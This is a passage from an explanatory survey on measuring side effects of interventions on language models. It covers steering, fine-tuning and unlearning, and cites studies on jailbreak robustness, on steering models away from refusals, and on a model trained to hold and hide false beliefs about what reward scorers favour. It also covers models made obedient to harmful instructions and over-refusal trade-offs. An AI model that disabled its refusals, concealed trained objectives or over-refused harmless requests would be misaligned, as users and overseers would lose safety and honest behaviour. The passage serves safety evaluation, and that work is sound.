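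Chen and colleagues measured how much this shortcut improves jailbreak scores. They let agents train a model against one jailbreak test at a time and rejected methods that caused too many refusals of harmless requests. On one test, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6 per cent. On another, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. A researcher who looked only at these scores would have chosen the rejected methods, even though in the worst case the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

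The same conflict appeared when agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Improving one safety behaviour rarely did significant harm to another, and 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten. But the highest-scoring attempt, at 48.0 on the combined measure, was rejected for over-refusal, and the best acceptable attempt scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 refused too much. In a 72-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable score was 38.7, and all 12 rejected attempts that scored higher also refused too much. Chen and colleagues note that a better method might avoid this trade-off, but a week of searching did not produce one.

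### How far the result extends

A trial on a much stronger model gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. These results do not show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training, because the scores covered only ten failures and came from the same kind of conversation that Sonnet 5 had optimised for.

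Chen and colleagues also note that their tests and simulated conversations only approximate behaviour in real use, and that the agents could not work on failures that were too rare or too new to have a test. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training. The main experiments measured only three general abilities, so a model could have lost others, such as writing clear explanations for pupils, without failing any check.

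## How to measure and forecast side effects on a chosen list of behaviours

To find out whether a fix has made the tutor's explanations worse, the company has to score explanations with and without the fix. It has to do the same for every other behaviour it wants to protect, so it needs a list of those behaviours and a way to score each one. Ong and colleagues did this for steering, where they steered dozens of behaviours one at a time and scored 67 behaviours each time. With small changes, their procedure also works for fine-tuning and other interventions.

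### Choosing behaviours and prompts

The 67 behaviours fall into seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues fixed the list in advance and did not drop behaviours to suit the results. The company's list might include accepting wrong answers (the target), accepting right ones, warmth, bluntness, giving explanations, admitting uncertainty and refusing harmful requests. Developers also need open-ended audits, because measuring a fixed list misses changes in behaviours that aren't on it.

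Each behaviour should have its own score, because a single summary score can hide side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* therefore describes each text by a list of attributes, such as reading difficulty.

The prompts must give each behaviour a chance to appear. A pupil who asks for 17 × 6 gives the tutor no reason to offer comfort or refuse, so you could not detect a loss of empathy from a thousand such prompts. Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, upset or angry messages, creative writing, and requests that are borderline harmful or only sound harmful. They wrote the prompts to make a behaviour possible without asking for it. For example, a prompt that tests refusal should make refusing a reasonable option for the model without telling it to refuse.

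The scores also need room to rise and fall. If the unsteered tutor already gets the highest score for warmth on every prompt, the test can detect a fall in warmth but not a rise.

### Checking the target and varying the dose

Before looking for side effects, the developer should confirm that the intervention changes its intended behaviour. Otherwise, finding no side effects may only mean that the intervention was too weak to do anything. Ong and colleagues counted a steering direction as valid if it significantly moved its own behaviour's score the right way in at least one set of prompts and never significantly moved it the wrong way. Of the 67 directions, 52 passed in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Behaviours whose directions failed were still checked for side effects, because steering one behaviour may change another that can't be steered directly.

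The next step is to try several doses, because a single dose may be too weak to show a side effect or so strong that it garbles the text. Ong and colleagues tested five evenly spaced doses of each direction, from a push against the behaviour to a push towards it, all within the range where the text stays coherent. They generated four answers per prompt at each dose. Twenty answers to each of 96 prompts for each of 67 directions made about 128,000 answers per model. A language model judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours.

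Testing several doses also makes comparisons between methods fairer. Suppose method A raises the tutor's firmness by 1 point and lowers its warmth by 0.3, while method B raises firmness by 0.5 and lowers warmth by 0.2. If B's effects grow in proportion, using it to match A's gain in firmness would lower warmth by 0.4, which is more than A does, even though B seems gentler in the original comparison.

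*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods in this way on two Gemma-2 models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, although at low strengths some methods improved behaviours they weren't targeting. Any activation-steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects on average. The average gives equal weight to 11 measures, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

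For fine-tuning, the dose could be the number of training steps. The developer can save copies of the model during training and run the same tests on each.

### One entry in the matrix

Ong and colleagues collect their results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Suppose the company wants the entry for firmness and bluntness. It steers the tutor towards and away from firmness, and the judge scores the bluntness of the answers to one prompt from 1 to 4:

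| Dose α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The company fits a straight line through these points:

slope = Σ (α − average α) × score / Σ (α − average α)²

The average dose is 0, so the top of the fraction is −4.0 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.3 + 4.8 = 1.0 and the bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The slope is 0.1 points per unit of dose. The doses span 4 units, so the total shift is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

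The matrix entry is the average slope over all prompts. To judge whether this average could be due to chance, the company divides it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If 96 prompts have an average slope of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√96 = 0.031, so the average is 3.3 standard errors from zero. If steering had no effect on bluntness, the probability of a result at least this extreme, called the p-value, would be about 0.002.

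The total shift is the difference between the strongest steering in one direction and the strongest in the other. A company that steers only towards firmness would move from a dose of 0 to 2 and see a shift of 0.2, half the total. The shifts that Ong and colleagues report also cover the full range of doses, so steering a model in only one direction should produce roughly half the reported shift.

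Fitting a straight line can also hide an effect. If bluntness were 2.4, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 at the five doses, the slope would be 0, even though a strong push in either direction raises bluntness by 0.4. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature among the significant effects. A straight line failed to fit in 12 to 23 per cent of the cases they tested, depending on the model, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, but most of the curves were slight.

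### Comparing with a random intervention

The developer should also repeat the measurement with a random intervention of the same strength, to rule out effects that any disturbance of the model would cause. In Ong and colleagues' study, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose, but this check covered only six combinations and one random seed.

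Random directions are a weak control, like the random planes in the refusal experiments. Yang and colleagues included a stronger one. They took the texts normally used to compute a steering direction, assigned them at random to the two contrasting groups, and computed a direction in the usual way. The resulting direction comes from real activations but is unrelated to the intended behaviour.

A suitable control for fine-tuning is the same amount of training on data without the feature of interest, such as the secure code used in the emergent misalignment experiments.

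### Correcting for many tests

Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05. This produces a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is no effect, so running many tests can produce many false alarms. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. If steering had no side effects, about 172 of those pairs would still have p-values below 0.05.

They therefore used a method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported effects that are not real. To keep this rate at or below 5 per cent, the researcher:

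1. Lists the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Gives each one a limit of 0.05 × its position in the list / the number of tests.
3. Finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit.
4. Reports that effect and every effect above it in the list.

Suppose the company tests five side effects:

| Behaviour | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
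| Giving explanations | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the company reports the first three effects. They include warmth, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit, because a later p-value is within its limit. The company does not report the effect on admitting uncertainty, though it would have if it had tested only that behaviour.

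The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It limits the chance of even one false alarm by requiring every p-value to be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only bluntness would pass. A few false alarms usually matter less than missing a real side effect, so controlling the false discovery rate is often the better choice.

In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 pairs passed the Benjamini–Hochberg test. If the method works as intended, no more than about 56 of them should be false positives on average. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain ways, but scores for different behaviours in the same answers may not meet that condition.

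A pair that fails the test may still have a side effect, because Ong and colleagues' design could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.10 to 0.12 points or more. Detecting shifts half that size would take about four times as many prompts.

### How common side effects are

Steering had significant side effects in 33 per cent of the tested pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B and in about 50 per cent in the other two models. On average, steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but the largest shifts in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. For example, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative, the tendency to volunteer suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points.

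Steering some behaviours causes far fewer side effects than steering others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, whereas steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. But the behaviours with the most side effects differed from model to model, so a company can't rely on measurements from another model.

One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in each matrix. It runs from giving short answers and little else to volunteering suggestions, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps. A developer with time for only a few tests should therefore include some of these behaviours. The length of the answers explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, so length alone does not account for the pattern.

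Testing only for elaboration would still miss many side effects, because between 43 and 50 per cent of the individual effects came mostly from something other than this pattern. In the two Gemma models, most of the effects on the core safety behaviours did too.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Comparing steering directions would take much less compute than generating 128,000 answers. Engineers often compare them using cosine similarity. If the directions for firmness and bluntness have a similarity of 0.7, an engineer might expect steering towards one to raise the other.

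Cosine similarity and the overlap between refusal planes are the same in both directions, but side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Any similarity measure gives one number for both effects, so for these pairs it must get one of the signs wrong.

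This argument explains only part of the failure. In the other 74 to 82 per cent of pairs, both effects had the same sign, so a symmetric measure could in principle predict every sign correctly. It could also predict half of the signs in the opposite-signed pairs, for a total of 87 to 91 per cent. Cosine similarity falls far short of that limit. In its simplest form, it explained 6 per cent of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent in Qwen. A likely reason is that the directions at one layer don't capture processing in later layers.

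Ong and colleagues found no positive relation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect of steering on refusal in any of the three models. Some engineers use a low similarity as a sign that steering will leave refusals alone, but a developer has to test refusals to find out whether steering weakens them.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It needs only ordinary answers from the unsteered model (1,288 to 2,039 of them, less than 2 per cent of the number needed for the full matrix). The researchers recorded the model's activations for these answers at two layers, the one where they would steer and one four or five layers later. The judge scored the same answers on all 67 behaviours.

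From this data they learned two things. For each behaviour, a probe r predicts the judge's score from the activations at the later layer. A map W predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. If v is the steering direction, then

forecast = (Wv) · r

Here Wv is the expected change at the later layer. Multiplying it by the probe, as when reading a feature, gives the expected change in the behaviour.

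The forecast effect of firmness on warmth can have the opposite sign to the forecast effect of warmth on firmness. Suppose the map keeps the first entry of a list and adds half of it to the second. The tutor's firmness direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5). With a warmth probe of (−0.6, 0.8), the forecast is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so steering towards firmness should make the tutor less warm. The warmth direction (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.6, 0.5). With a firmness probe of (0.5, 1), the forecast is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so steering towards warmth should make the tutor firmer.

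To test the forecast, the researchers held back each behaviour's measured side effects in turn and tried to predict them. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, at 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the difference is too small to confirm for any one model. The forecast was better at ranking side effects from the largest fall to the largest rise. For newly steered behaviours, its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also covers behaviours that have no working steering direction, which cosine similarity can't do reliably. But repeating the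 measurement would give a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast leaves most of the predictable variation unexplained.

These correlations also cover only the behaviours that the probes detected reliably in ordinary text, which were 37 to 46 of the 67, depending on the model. With all 67 included, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

The forecast is poor at predicting which effects will be largest. The tenth of effects it ranked highest included only 18 to 23 per cent of the tenth that were actually largest, so it missed about four in five of the effects a developer would most want to know about. When it did identify one of these large effects, it got the sign right at least 90 per cent of the time.

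How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, since some shift easily whatever the developer steers. Ranking behaviours by their average shift in earlier measurements therefore finds the largest effects better than the forecast does. Of the five behaviours this ranking placed highest for each steering direction, 42 to 54 per cent were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25 to 34 per cent of the forecast's top five. But the ranking requires a matrix of earlier measurements. A company that already has one can use the ranking to decide which behaviours to test and the forecast to predict whether they will rise or fall.

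### How far to trust the judge

The matrices are computed from the scores of a single judge, the language model Gemma-4-31B. The probes were trained on its scores too, so the forecast predicts the score this judge would give an answer. A second judge from another model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored part of the data and ranked the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one judge, although two language models can make the same mistakes.

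The check against human ratings was less reassuring. Ong and colleagues chose 15 behaviours that featured in their main results and required a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between the judge and a human rater on 20 answers for each. Only four passed: detecting harmful intent, empathy, keeping things simple for beginners, and using analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. The only rater was one of the researchers, who didn't see the judge's scores but was correcting ratings drafted by a language model, which may have raised the agreement. A failure doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, since one person's ratings of 20 answers are uncertain. But the results for the other 11 behaviours are supported only by agreement between language models.

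If a judge scores every answer 0.3 points too high for warmth, the error cancels when the company compares the tutor with and without steering. But an error distorts the comparison if it depends on something that steering changes. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points to long answers only, and steering makes most answers long. The tutor's average warmth score will then rise even though only the length of its answers has changed. To catch this, the company can have two people score a sample of steered and unsteered answers without telling them which is which. If the judge's scores differ from theirs by about the same amount in both groups, its measurement of the change is probably sound.

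### Repeating on new prompts

A side effect should also appear on prompts that weren't used to find it. Ong and colleagues built each matrix twice, from separate halves of their prompts. The two versions ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and agreed on the sign of at least 99 of the 100 largest effects. But both halves came from the same six sets of prompts, so this doesn't test whether the effects hold on other kinds of prompts.

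Yang and colleagues tested a larger change by giving models steered with English examples the same kind of request in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. One of their methods subtracts average activations, as the tutor's company does. In Gemma-2-2B, its results on two-point scales were:

| Change from the unsteered model | English | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of the intended concept | +0.31 | +0.31 |
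| Relevance to the request | −0.27 | −0.61 |
| Fluency | −0.26 | −0.58 |

The intended effect carried over completely, but the side effects more than doubled. Each figure compares the steered model with the unsteered one in the same language, so the model's weaker Korean, for example, doesn't explain the difference. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell more for 9. A company that repeated only its sycophancy test in Spanish might conclude that the fix worked equally well there and miss that the answers had become worse.

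The company should also choose the dose on one set of prompts and measure its effects on another. If it tries ten doses and picks the one with the best scores, part of that dose's advantage will be luck.

### Side effects on safety benchmarks

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) instead used existing tests, many with fixed correct answers, to compare several steering methods.

| | Ong and colleagues | Siu and colleagues |
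|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 47 to 52 per model, in both directions | Less refusal, two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias |
| Measured | 67 behaviours on the same 96 prompts | Nine areas of behaviour and ability, using 18 datasets |
| Scoring | One language model | Fixed answers for some tests, language models for others |
| Methods | One | Five |
| Dose | Five doses per direction | The best setting on separate validation data |
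| Main models | Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a model. Siu and colleagues distinguish answers that contradict a supplied text from answers that invent facts with no source. They steered models away from refusing to find out what else changes when someone disables a safeguard.

They summarise side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

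entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²)

The average covers all the datasets outside the steered area. If one score rises by 0.10, another falls by 0.10 and a third stays the same, the average change is 0, but the entanglement is √(0.02/3) ≈ 0.08. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as much as losses, so the developer still has to look at the separate scores.

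Reasoning was hardly affected, with average entanglement below 2 per cent. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and keeping users talking unnecessarily, and on moral and political judgements. Some scores for social behaviours fell by as much as 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political views to the left by up to 28 per cent and another's to the right by up to 25 per cent.

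The side effects also depended on the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods reduced invented facts, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. Ong and colleagues used only one method, so their matrix may not predict another method's side effects, even in the same model.

Siu and colleagues also tested ways to limit side effects. By default, they excluded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering kept most of that effectiveness with fewer side effects. It worked less well against bias because the condition did not separate prompts about bias from the ordinary prompts they resembled.

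### Testing related behaviours under pressure

A developer can't test everything, and a careful choice of tests matters more than a long list. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of what an intervention leaves unchanged into three parts:

- General specificity: whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: whether it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
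- Robust specificity: whether it keeps those related behaviours when the prompts change, including when someone is trying to break them.

Their main case was steering against over-refusal, so that a model would explain, for example, how to make a realistic prop knife for a play but still refuse harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They either gave each method examples of harmful requests and refusals to preserve, or used a method designed to protect refusals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

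| Test | Score before steering | Change, across the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.45 | +0.02 to +0.06 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 |
| Safety on the same kind of request with a jailbreak | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |

Safety against jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. Judged by the first four rows alone, the fix looks fairly successful, with only one method clearly reducing safety on plain harmful requests.

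Results on the other tests were mostly good, but one method cut Qwen's exam score from 0.62 to 0.33, and three methods reduced the safety of Llama-3.2-3B on plain harmful requests by 7 or 8 points. The published version of the paper adds a second case, steering against answers that are unfaithful to a supplied text. Related behaviours again held up on ordinary tests but not when conditions changed.

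Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, where harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak. Like the map in the JSON-steering study, this one is only suggestive. Goyal and Daumé also warn that tuning the steering on known jailbreaks may not protect a model against new ones.

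The most revealing tests in this study were those closest to the target behaviour, under conditions that made the right response difficult. General ability tests and easy versions of the closest tests missed the problem. For a tutor steered to reject wrong answers, the closest related behaviour is accepting right ones. The company could first test this with "I got 102 for 17 × 6, is that right?", then with the harder "I got 102, but my friend is sure it's 112, so I'm probably wrong." A tutor that has learned to contradict pupils might pass the first test and fail the second.

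## How to find side effects that nobody listed

Testing a fixed list of behaviours can only reveal changes in those behaviours. The tutor's company might score warmth, bluntness and refusals, and never find out that its retrained tutor now sets extra homework.

A listed behaviour can also change without affecting its score, because many tests score only a small part of the answer. Common personality tests for models measure whether a model agrees with a statement by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Two models can both answer "No" but give quite different reasons.

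To find side effects that nobody thought to test for, researchers compare the original model with the changed one. They can compare the text that the two models write, or the scores and activations that produce it.

### Comparing answers automatically

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the comparison of written answers. Their procedure works as follows:

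1. Group the prompts by topic. The researchers used 135 groups of statements about traits and opinions ("persona prompts"), 50 groups of unfinished Wikipedia sentences, mostly about people, professions and beliefs, and 15 groups of questions about common misconceptions.
2. Have both models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each group, show GPT-5 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe how they differ in at most 100 words.
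4. Test the description blind. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, receives the description and one new answer with its prompt, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It rates 80 to 400 answers per description, half from each model.
5. Keep the descriptions that pass a significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.
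6. Have GPT-5 summarise the themes that recur among them.

The test uses new prompts, so a description that fitted the first answers only by chance should fail. To stop GPT-5 from repeatedly describing the most obvious difference, the researchers regularly told it which themes it had already covered. In one trial, leaving this out raised the number of validated descriptions from 117 to 124 out of 135, but the descriptions overlapped more.

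### What AUC measures

Each description's score is its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed model, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose the description is "the changed tutor corrects the pupil without any praise". The judge rates three answers from the original tutor 80, 60 and 40, and three from the changed tutor 70, 30 and 20. Pairing each original answer with each changed one gives nine pairs. The 80 is higher than all three of the changed tutor's ratings, and the 60 and the 40 are each higher than two, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A useless description would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

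Small samples can produce a high AUC by luck. For a useless description, the standard error is about

1/√(3N)

where N is the number of ratings. It is 0.053 for 120 ratings and 0.029 for 400. An AUC of 0.58 is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above chance with 120 ratings, but 2.8 with 400.

### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues first looked for differences they had planted. They told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism, and compared it with the original. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, using only prompts written for the other 35.

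In every run, at least one validated description matched the planted persona. On average, 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced a match. A language model classified the matches, and its labels agreed with those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest persona to recover, with matches from only 10 per cent of groups, probably because the model given that persona rarely expressed it.

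The average AUC was 0.94, but this was an easy test because an instruction to adopt a persona affects nearly every answer. In the three real cases that followed, validated descriptions had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74.

### Three real interventions

The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona prompts (of 135) | Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | Misconception questions (of 15) | Ratings per description |
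|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 120 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 200 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 400 |

The model trained on another's reasoning was Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned from texts by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it reasoned in steps and kept to the topic. It also more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own, supported human oversight and rejected discrimination. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these tendencies from DeepSeek-R1, whose training had included human feedback. On statements about narcissism, its rate of agreement rose by only 0.04, but the description of how its answers differed from the original model's had an AUC of 0.90. The trained model analysed the statements, while the original had bluntly endorsed or rejected them.

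For the editing case, the researchers used ROME to change ten facts in Llama-3-8B. One edit made "Tirana", the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Another made "Tajikistan" the answer to a similar question. The yes-or-no persona scores changed by an average of only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the edited model completed sentences about film and television actors, it often portrayed them as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims with links to Albania or the USSR. This description had an AUC of 0.877 on its own group of prompts, but only 0.555 on other groups.

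The likely cause is spillover from the edits. If so, repeating the experiment with ten facts about other places should move the drift to other countries. The edited model also tended to answer personal statements with diagnoses and rating scales, which may be due to the question format of the edits.

The edited model was also more willing to accept deception as a means to good ends, but the evidence for this is weaker. That description had an AUC of 0.583, so someone using the judge's ratings to tell which of two answers came from the edited model would be right about 58 per cent of the time. This result is a reason for a developer to run a dedicated test of deception.

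The unlearning case was a Llama-2-7B model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the differences on persona prompts passed, even with 400 ratings each, but about ten passed on the Wikipedia sentences. The changed model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. None of these descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effects were small, and the highest AUC was 0.644.

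The results also depended on the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-5-nano, the number of validated differences for unlearning fell from ten to one or two across all three sets of prompts, and the number for the factual edits roughly halved. The other judges were probably worse at detecting faint differences. The drop doesn't mean that Qwen's results were false alarms, because a judge that doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't produce a high AUC through bias alone.

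### What a validated difference leaves open

A high AUC shows that the judge can use the description to tell the models' answers apart, but not that every part of the description is true. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description because the combination separates the models better. If it wrote that the changed tutor is "colder, briefer and less accurate", the description could pass just because the tutor is briefer. The company should therefore test each part separately. It should also test the summary of themes, since Pope and colleagues tested the descriptions but not the themes.

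The description also doesn't explain the difference. "Turns actors into Albanian exiles" describes what the edited model does but doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible.

The procedure also works poorly for rare behaviours. Suppose a changed model gives harmful advice in 3.4 per cent of its answers and otherwise writes like the original. Even with a perfect judge, the AUC would be only

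0.5 + 0.034/2 = 0.517

which is within one standard error of chance for 400 ratings.

The 3.4 per cent comes from a real model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, detected its harmful advice by comparing its answers with the original model's. A language model first listed the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chats, and the researchers grouped similar differences and summarised each group. For 500 new prompts, a judge then decided which model's answer fitted a description better, or that neither did. It found harmful advice on 17 prompts, always from the retrained model. If both models were equally likely to give such advice, the chance of all 17 coming from the retrained model would be 1 in 131,072. The comparison also showed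 that the retrained model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method that passes both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and compares how often each feature is active. It was about as accurate as the simpler method but described smaller details. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simpler method detected more tables in the newer version's answers, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

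Both methods missed the main change in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought out this assumption, and even then it rarely appeared in the answers. The methods found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and occasional repetition. Prompts closer to the model's intended use would help, so the tutor's company should use real messages from pupils.

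### Tendencies below the surface

A model may become more likely to use a word without using it often enough for anyone to notice. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore compare the scores that two models give to every possible next token:

difference = score in the changed model − score in the original model

Suppose the probability of "homework" at some point in a text rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The word would still be too rare to notice in a sample of answers, but its score would rise by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) if the other scores stayed much the same.

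The researchers run both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each text, record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then rank the tokens by how often they appear in the resulting 30,000 lists. If "homework" ranked near the top for the retrained tutor, even on articles about cooking or football, the company would know to check for side effects involving homework.

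Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama-3.3-70B model. Other researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what automatic scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. The top tokens included clues to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Some teams had used other methods to investigate a model with the same 52 beliefs and failed after tens of hours of work.

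These clues are easier to recognise if you already have the list of beliefs. "Math" counted as a clue to the belief that answers to maths questions should reassure the user, but few investigators would guess that from the word alone. The results also depended on the texts. Colour words, a clue to a belief about answers in Spanish, came up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. But in a separate experiment, the list of tokens helped a GPT-5 agent that could question both models work out what the changed model had been trained on.

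### Comparing activations

Researchers can also look for changes inside the models, an approach called model diffing (some also use the term for comparisons of outputs). If they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, they would get two lists of features with no clear correspondence between them. A crosscoder learns one list for both models. It reads the activations of both on the same text and gives each feature a single strength z but two directions, b for the original model and f for the changed one:

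original activations ≈ Σ z × b

changed activations ≈ Σ z × f

Suppose that for a chemistry feature, b has length 2 and f has length 0.5. The feature contributes a quarter as much in the changed model as in the original, which suggests that the intervention suppressed it. If b were close to zero and f were long, the feature would be new.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to predict side effects without access to the data used to change the model. The method, MNEME, trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of ordinary text to get roughly 100,000 features from one layer. It measures which features grew or shrank after the change, uses Llama-3.1-70B to describe those features from the texts that activate them most, and sorts the descriptions into subjects such as chemistry or law.

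The researchers tried it on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, a Qwen model trained on insecure code, and two versions of Llama-2-7B that had become more likely to follow harmful instructions. One had learned absolute obedience from ten examples, and the other had been trained on a standard set of harmless instructions. As baselines, they picked answers at random and had GPT-4o guess the side effects from the type of training.

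| Intervention | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge | Exam subjects (MMLU) in which scores fell | 92–98% | 41–47% | 47% |
| Training on insecure code | Harmful behaviours | 68% | 28% | 50% |
| Ten examples of obedience | Harmful behaviours | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| Harmless instructions | Harmful behaviours | 93% | 94% | 50% |

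After Llama-3-8B unlearned hazardous biology, its accuracy in professional medicine fell from 75 to 26 per cent. Its accuracy in professional law also fell by 7 percentage points, which would have been hard to guess.

The percentages may overstate how well MNEME works. For unlearning, they measure the share of damaged subjects that it named. False alarms don't count, so a method that named all 57 subjects would score 100 per cent. In another test of the insecure-code model, on the subjects of the harder exam MMLU-Pro, even random guesses produced no false alarms, apparently because every subject counted as damaged. On harmless instructions, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside the model. The paper also gives conflicting figures. Zephyr-7B, one of the three unlearning models, scores 98 per cent in the text but 88 in a chart, and the introduction gives 50 per cent for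 insecure code.

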